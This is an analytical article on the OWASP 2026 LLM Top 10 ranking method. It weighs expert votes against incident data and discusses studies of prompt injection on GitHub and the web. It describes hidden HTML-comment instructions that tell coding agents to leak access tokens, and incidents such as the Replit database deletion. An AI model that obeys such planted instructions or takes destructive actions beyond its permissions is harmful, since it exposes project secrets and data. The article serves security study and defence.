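Lambros and Wilson attribute Prompt Injection's low incident rank to active defenses, which make successful public exploits rarer. They attribute Misinformation's higher incident rank to the many deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation in the corpus. They add that experts may rank it lower because it overlaps with other categories and because many of the incidents describe harm from AI rather than a vulnerability in a language model. Lambros and Wilson give similar reasons for Weaponized LLM Abuse, whose definition is broad enough to cover 863 incidents.

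They consider Persistent Memory Poisoning and MCP Tool Interface Exploitation (attacks through the standard that connects models to tools) too new to have many public incidents. They place both in the experts' top five, although their own figures rank MCP Tool Interface Exploitation seventh. If newness explains the shortage of incidents, both should climb the incident ranking as more companies deploy agents with tools and long-term memory.

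None of the five explanations implies that the vote was wrong. Lambros and Wilson attribute low incident counts to delays in the record or to defenses that prevented incidents, and high counts to categories that are too broad. Each explanation may be correct, but they proposed them after seeing the results, so the same results can't also confirm them.

In its published list, as quoted by Invicti, OWASP interprets the Misinformation result as showing that the failure happens more often than the vote assumes, because a wrong answer can now trigger a wrong action in other software. Lambros and Wilson put the probability that the two rankings disagree about Misinformation at 99%, but warn that this doesn't measure how underrated the risk is. Their caution is justified because a political deepfake is poor evidence about wrong answers in automated workflows. Misinformation's second place also rests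 on AIAAIC records, for which they had no direct measurement of the classifier's precision.

The two rankings could disagree even if both were perfect, because respondents scored importance, which includes how bad the damage could be, while the incident ranking measures frequency. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP security tool, made a similar point to ReversingLabs, saying that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incidents reflect what has caused harm. His description of the incidents overstates the harm they record, because about 95% of the records in the corpus are vulnerabilities, many of which may never have harmed anyone.

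The two rankings agree best on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is near the top of both. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says they agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. Lambros and Wilson don't include that risk among their examples of firm agreement.

### What a quarter of the weight changed

OWASP ordered the 2026 list by blending the two signals. Lambros and Wilson put each candidate's expert rank and incident rate on a common scale, as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. If *V* is the result for the vote and *D* the result for the incident data, with higher numbers meaning a more serious risk, then

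$$\text{blended score} = 0.75\,V + 0.25\,D$$

They calculated this for each of 16,000 draws from their statistical model, which gives a range of plausible positions for each entry.

The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that the vote counts for more than incident data because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgment. But Lambros and Wilson mention that practitioners' votes may be biased by what they have read recently and by the order of the previous list.

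The leaders also said that a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the gap between the vote and the data is wide, but it doesn't seem to have moved the two entries with the widest gaps that far. Prompt Injection stayed in the top three in 99% of the draws, and Misinformation reached the top five in fewer than 5%. Misinformation rose from ninth place in 2025 to seventh, but Lambros and Wilson found no support for any particular order among the last four entries. First place is also uncertain, because a simpler blend that uses only the ranks puts Sensitive Information Disclosure ahead of Prompt Injection.

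The vote alone determined the positions of Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Unbounded Consumption. Nearly all the incidents for these three entries come from one part of the corpus, so Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many the classifier missed. Unbounded Consumption's own incident count didn't contribute to its rise from tenth to sixth, the largest climb on the list.

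The blend also didn't decide which risks made the list. All ten entries from 2025 stayed, and the blend reordered them. Persistent Memory Poisoning was fourth in the vote and was left off, while Misinformation was thirteenth and stayed on. Applying the same weights to the ranks in the table gives

$$\text{Persistent Memory Poisoning: } 0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 16 = 7$$

$$\text{Misinformation: } 0.75 \times 13 + 0.25 \times 2 = 10.25$$

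where a lower number means a higher priority. This is only a rough check, because the real blend uses incident rates and combines some merged risks. There may also be good reasons for the omission. The 2026 definition of Prompt Injection includes instructions stored in memory, and the Agentic Top 10 has its own entry for memory poisoning.

The omitted candidates also show why coverage makes a poor target. Someone designing a list for high coverage would choose Weaponized LLM Abuse over Persistent Memory Poisoning, which has almost no incidents in the corpus and would barely change coverage. Adding Weaponized LLM Abuse could raise coverage by up to 13 percentage points, but it would give application builders little to do.

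Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because using other classifiers didn't change the order of the result. That test concerned the labels behind the incident ranking, so it shows that that ranking is stable but can't show that the respondents were right.

### What the "defense effect" predicts

If OWASP had ranked by incidents alone, Prompt Injection would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect". Its 2026 document, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, explains, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this account, the low count results from teams' security work, and a team that cut back on that work would soon see more incidents.

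The effect is plausible in principle. Few people die of diseases that nearly everyone is vaccinated against, and that isn't a reason to stop vaccinating. But a low count can have other causes. Let *A* be the number of attempted attacks, *s* the share that succeed, *p* the share of successes that somebody makes public, and *c* the share of those that a labeler classifies as Prompt Injection. The number in the record is then

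$$N = A \times s \times p \times c$$

OWASP's explanation is that *s* is low. A low value of any of the other variables could produce the same *N*. For example, if *p* is 20% and *c* is 50%, then 100,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.1% produce ten recorded incidents, and so do 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 10%.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Defenses work | Attackers try often, and they succeed much more often against similar systems with weaker defenses |
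| Few people try | Logs from deployed systems contain few attempts, even where defenses are weak |
| Companies don't report | Private logs and confidential reports contain many successful attacks that never became public |
| Labels name another flaw | Relabeling the same records, with several labels allowed, raises the count |

There is already some evidence for the last explanation. Prompt Injection was the third most common entry in Shifat and colleagues' sample, where an advisory could have several labels, but Lambros and Wilson's models could assign only one label to each record. If a planted instruction leads to command injection, a labeler can reasonably choose the entry for the faulty code, and the prompt injection isn't counted. Correcting for classifier errors doesn't add it back, because the answer key also has only one final label for each record.

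The defense effect also fits the corpus badly. The formula describes attacks, but most records are vulnerabilities, and a researcher can publish an advisory for a flaw that no one has exploited. Teams that work hard to defend against injection should find more such flaws, at least at first, which would raise the count. Their work would lower it only if it kept the flaws out of released products.

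Under-reporting is also likely, because a company can fix its own chatbot without telling anyone. Reporting rules could change this for some kinds of incidents more than others. Constantin notes that Europe's newest reporting duty, which took effect on 11 September 2026, was aimed at problems other than Excessive Agency. The duty, part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. An agent that deletes the wrong files using a permission it was given may not qualify as either.

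Steve Wilson's own comments make it harder to credit defenses for the low incident count. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better detection can't explain the low count. Defenses could still reduce incidents by limiting what a model can access after a successful injection, so his comments don't rule out the explanation, but OWASP would need evidence that such limits are common.

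Prompt Injection's incident rank may not be unusually low. The interval for that rank runs from fourth to eighteenth, so the corpus is consistent with a rank well inside the top ten.

### Counting attempted attacks

Two studies from 2026 supply some of the missing data on attempts. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for hidden instructions to AI agents. Anyone can post these, and many projects now have agents that read them. Instructions can be hidden in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent usually receives with the rest of the text.

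The search used software to find the hidden text and two language models to select likely instructions. After removing text copied from projects' own templates, reviewers checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They confirmed that 2,281 were instructions to AI agents, two-thirds of them from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

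Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the project first. In one, from July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. The attacker hid a comment in it for the agent that looks for duplicate reports, naming the agent's real command-line tool and telling the agent to copy the project's access token into a place where a later step might leak it.

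This supports the idea that few people try. But most items on GitHub probably never reach an agent that can do damage, so the rate per item understates the risk to a project that runs one. The study also left out visible instructions and declared security tests. Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, a security company, so they have no obvious commercial reason to make the threat look small.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. When the researchers first removed HTML comments from the text, none succeeded. This is direct evidence that a simple defense can stop these attacks, but not that most projects have one. Nakibly and Babo mention only one platform that removes the comments before its agent reads the text. They also cite demonstrations in which researchers stole credentials from current commercial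 coding agents, so a skilled attacker can still succeed.

What happened to the 43 attacks suggests that many go unnoticed. One account posted 11 of them in its own repositories and later removed some. Of the other 32, 30 were still on GitHub unchanged when the researchers checked in November 2026. Maintainers may have noticed them and left them up. But if nobody noticed, a successful attack could also be missing from every incident database.

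In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs on the open web for known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 cases, about one per 100,000 URLs. Site operators had placed 81% of these on their own sites. Many seem intended to disrupt or identify AI crawlers, and the most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. A model can follow an instruction like that exactly without causing anything an editor would record as an incident.

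Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models and found that models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time. The highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Low compliance is consistent with the defense effect if developers trained the models to resist injection, but it is also consistent with most instructions on the web being too clumsy to be likely to work.

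Neither study can settle the question, because neither tracked which attempted attacks succeeded in practice and which successes were publicly reported. A company that runs agents for many customers could come closer by counting the attempts in its logs, comparing success rates for customers with and without a particular defense, and checking how many successes were made public. Since customers with stronger defenses may also attract more attacks, the fairest comparison would assign the defense at random in a test environment and send the same attacks to both groups.

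### When a match leads to a useful control

A list with the single entry "AI causes harm" would cover every incident in the AIID but give no useful guidance. The Supply Chain entry has a milder version of this problem. It adds at least 20 percentage points to coverage of the sampled advisories, but a package's developer often can't learn from it what to fix. Narrower entries usually offer better advice but cover fewer incidents.

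A better measure would count an incident only if one of the list's recommended controls would have prevented it or reduced the harm:

$$\text{control coverage} = \frac{\text{incidents that a recommended control would have prevented or reduced}}{\text{all recorded incidents}}$$

The Replit database deletion would count, because OWASP advises removing permissions that a model doesn't need. The Copilot data leak would also count, because a limit on fetching outside images could have stopped it. The companion chatbot case partly matches the Misinformation entry but probably wouldn't count, because checking facts doesn't make a conversation safe for a distressed child.

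Control coverage is harder to measure because someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. For 80% of Kumar and colleagues' records, the sources didn't establish whether any safeguard had worked. A control can also go out of date while its entry stays the same. Invicti reports that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough for Unbounded Consumption, since a single request can now trigger a very large amount of computation. If that happened to a company that had limited only the number of requests, the incident would match the entry even though the company had followed the older advice.

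Practitioners also disagree about which controls work. OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, told ReversingLabs that this lets security teams control the problem, because software can enforce permissions reliably even when a model behaves unpredictably. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize worries that companies will respond with more gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates new behavior each time, and that fast feedback and repair would work better.

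Maccherone's approach suits failures that a team can detect and reverse. It would have done little for stolen data, which nobody can take back, so permissions still have to come first for actions that can't be undone. Reviewers could test both sides' claims on the same incidents by judging whether tighter permissions or faster feedback would have limited the damage in each one.
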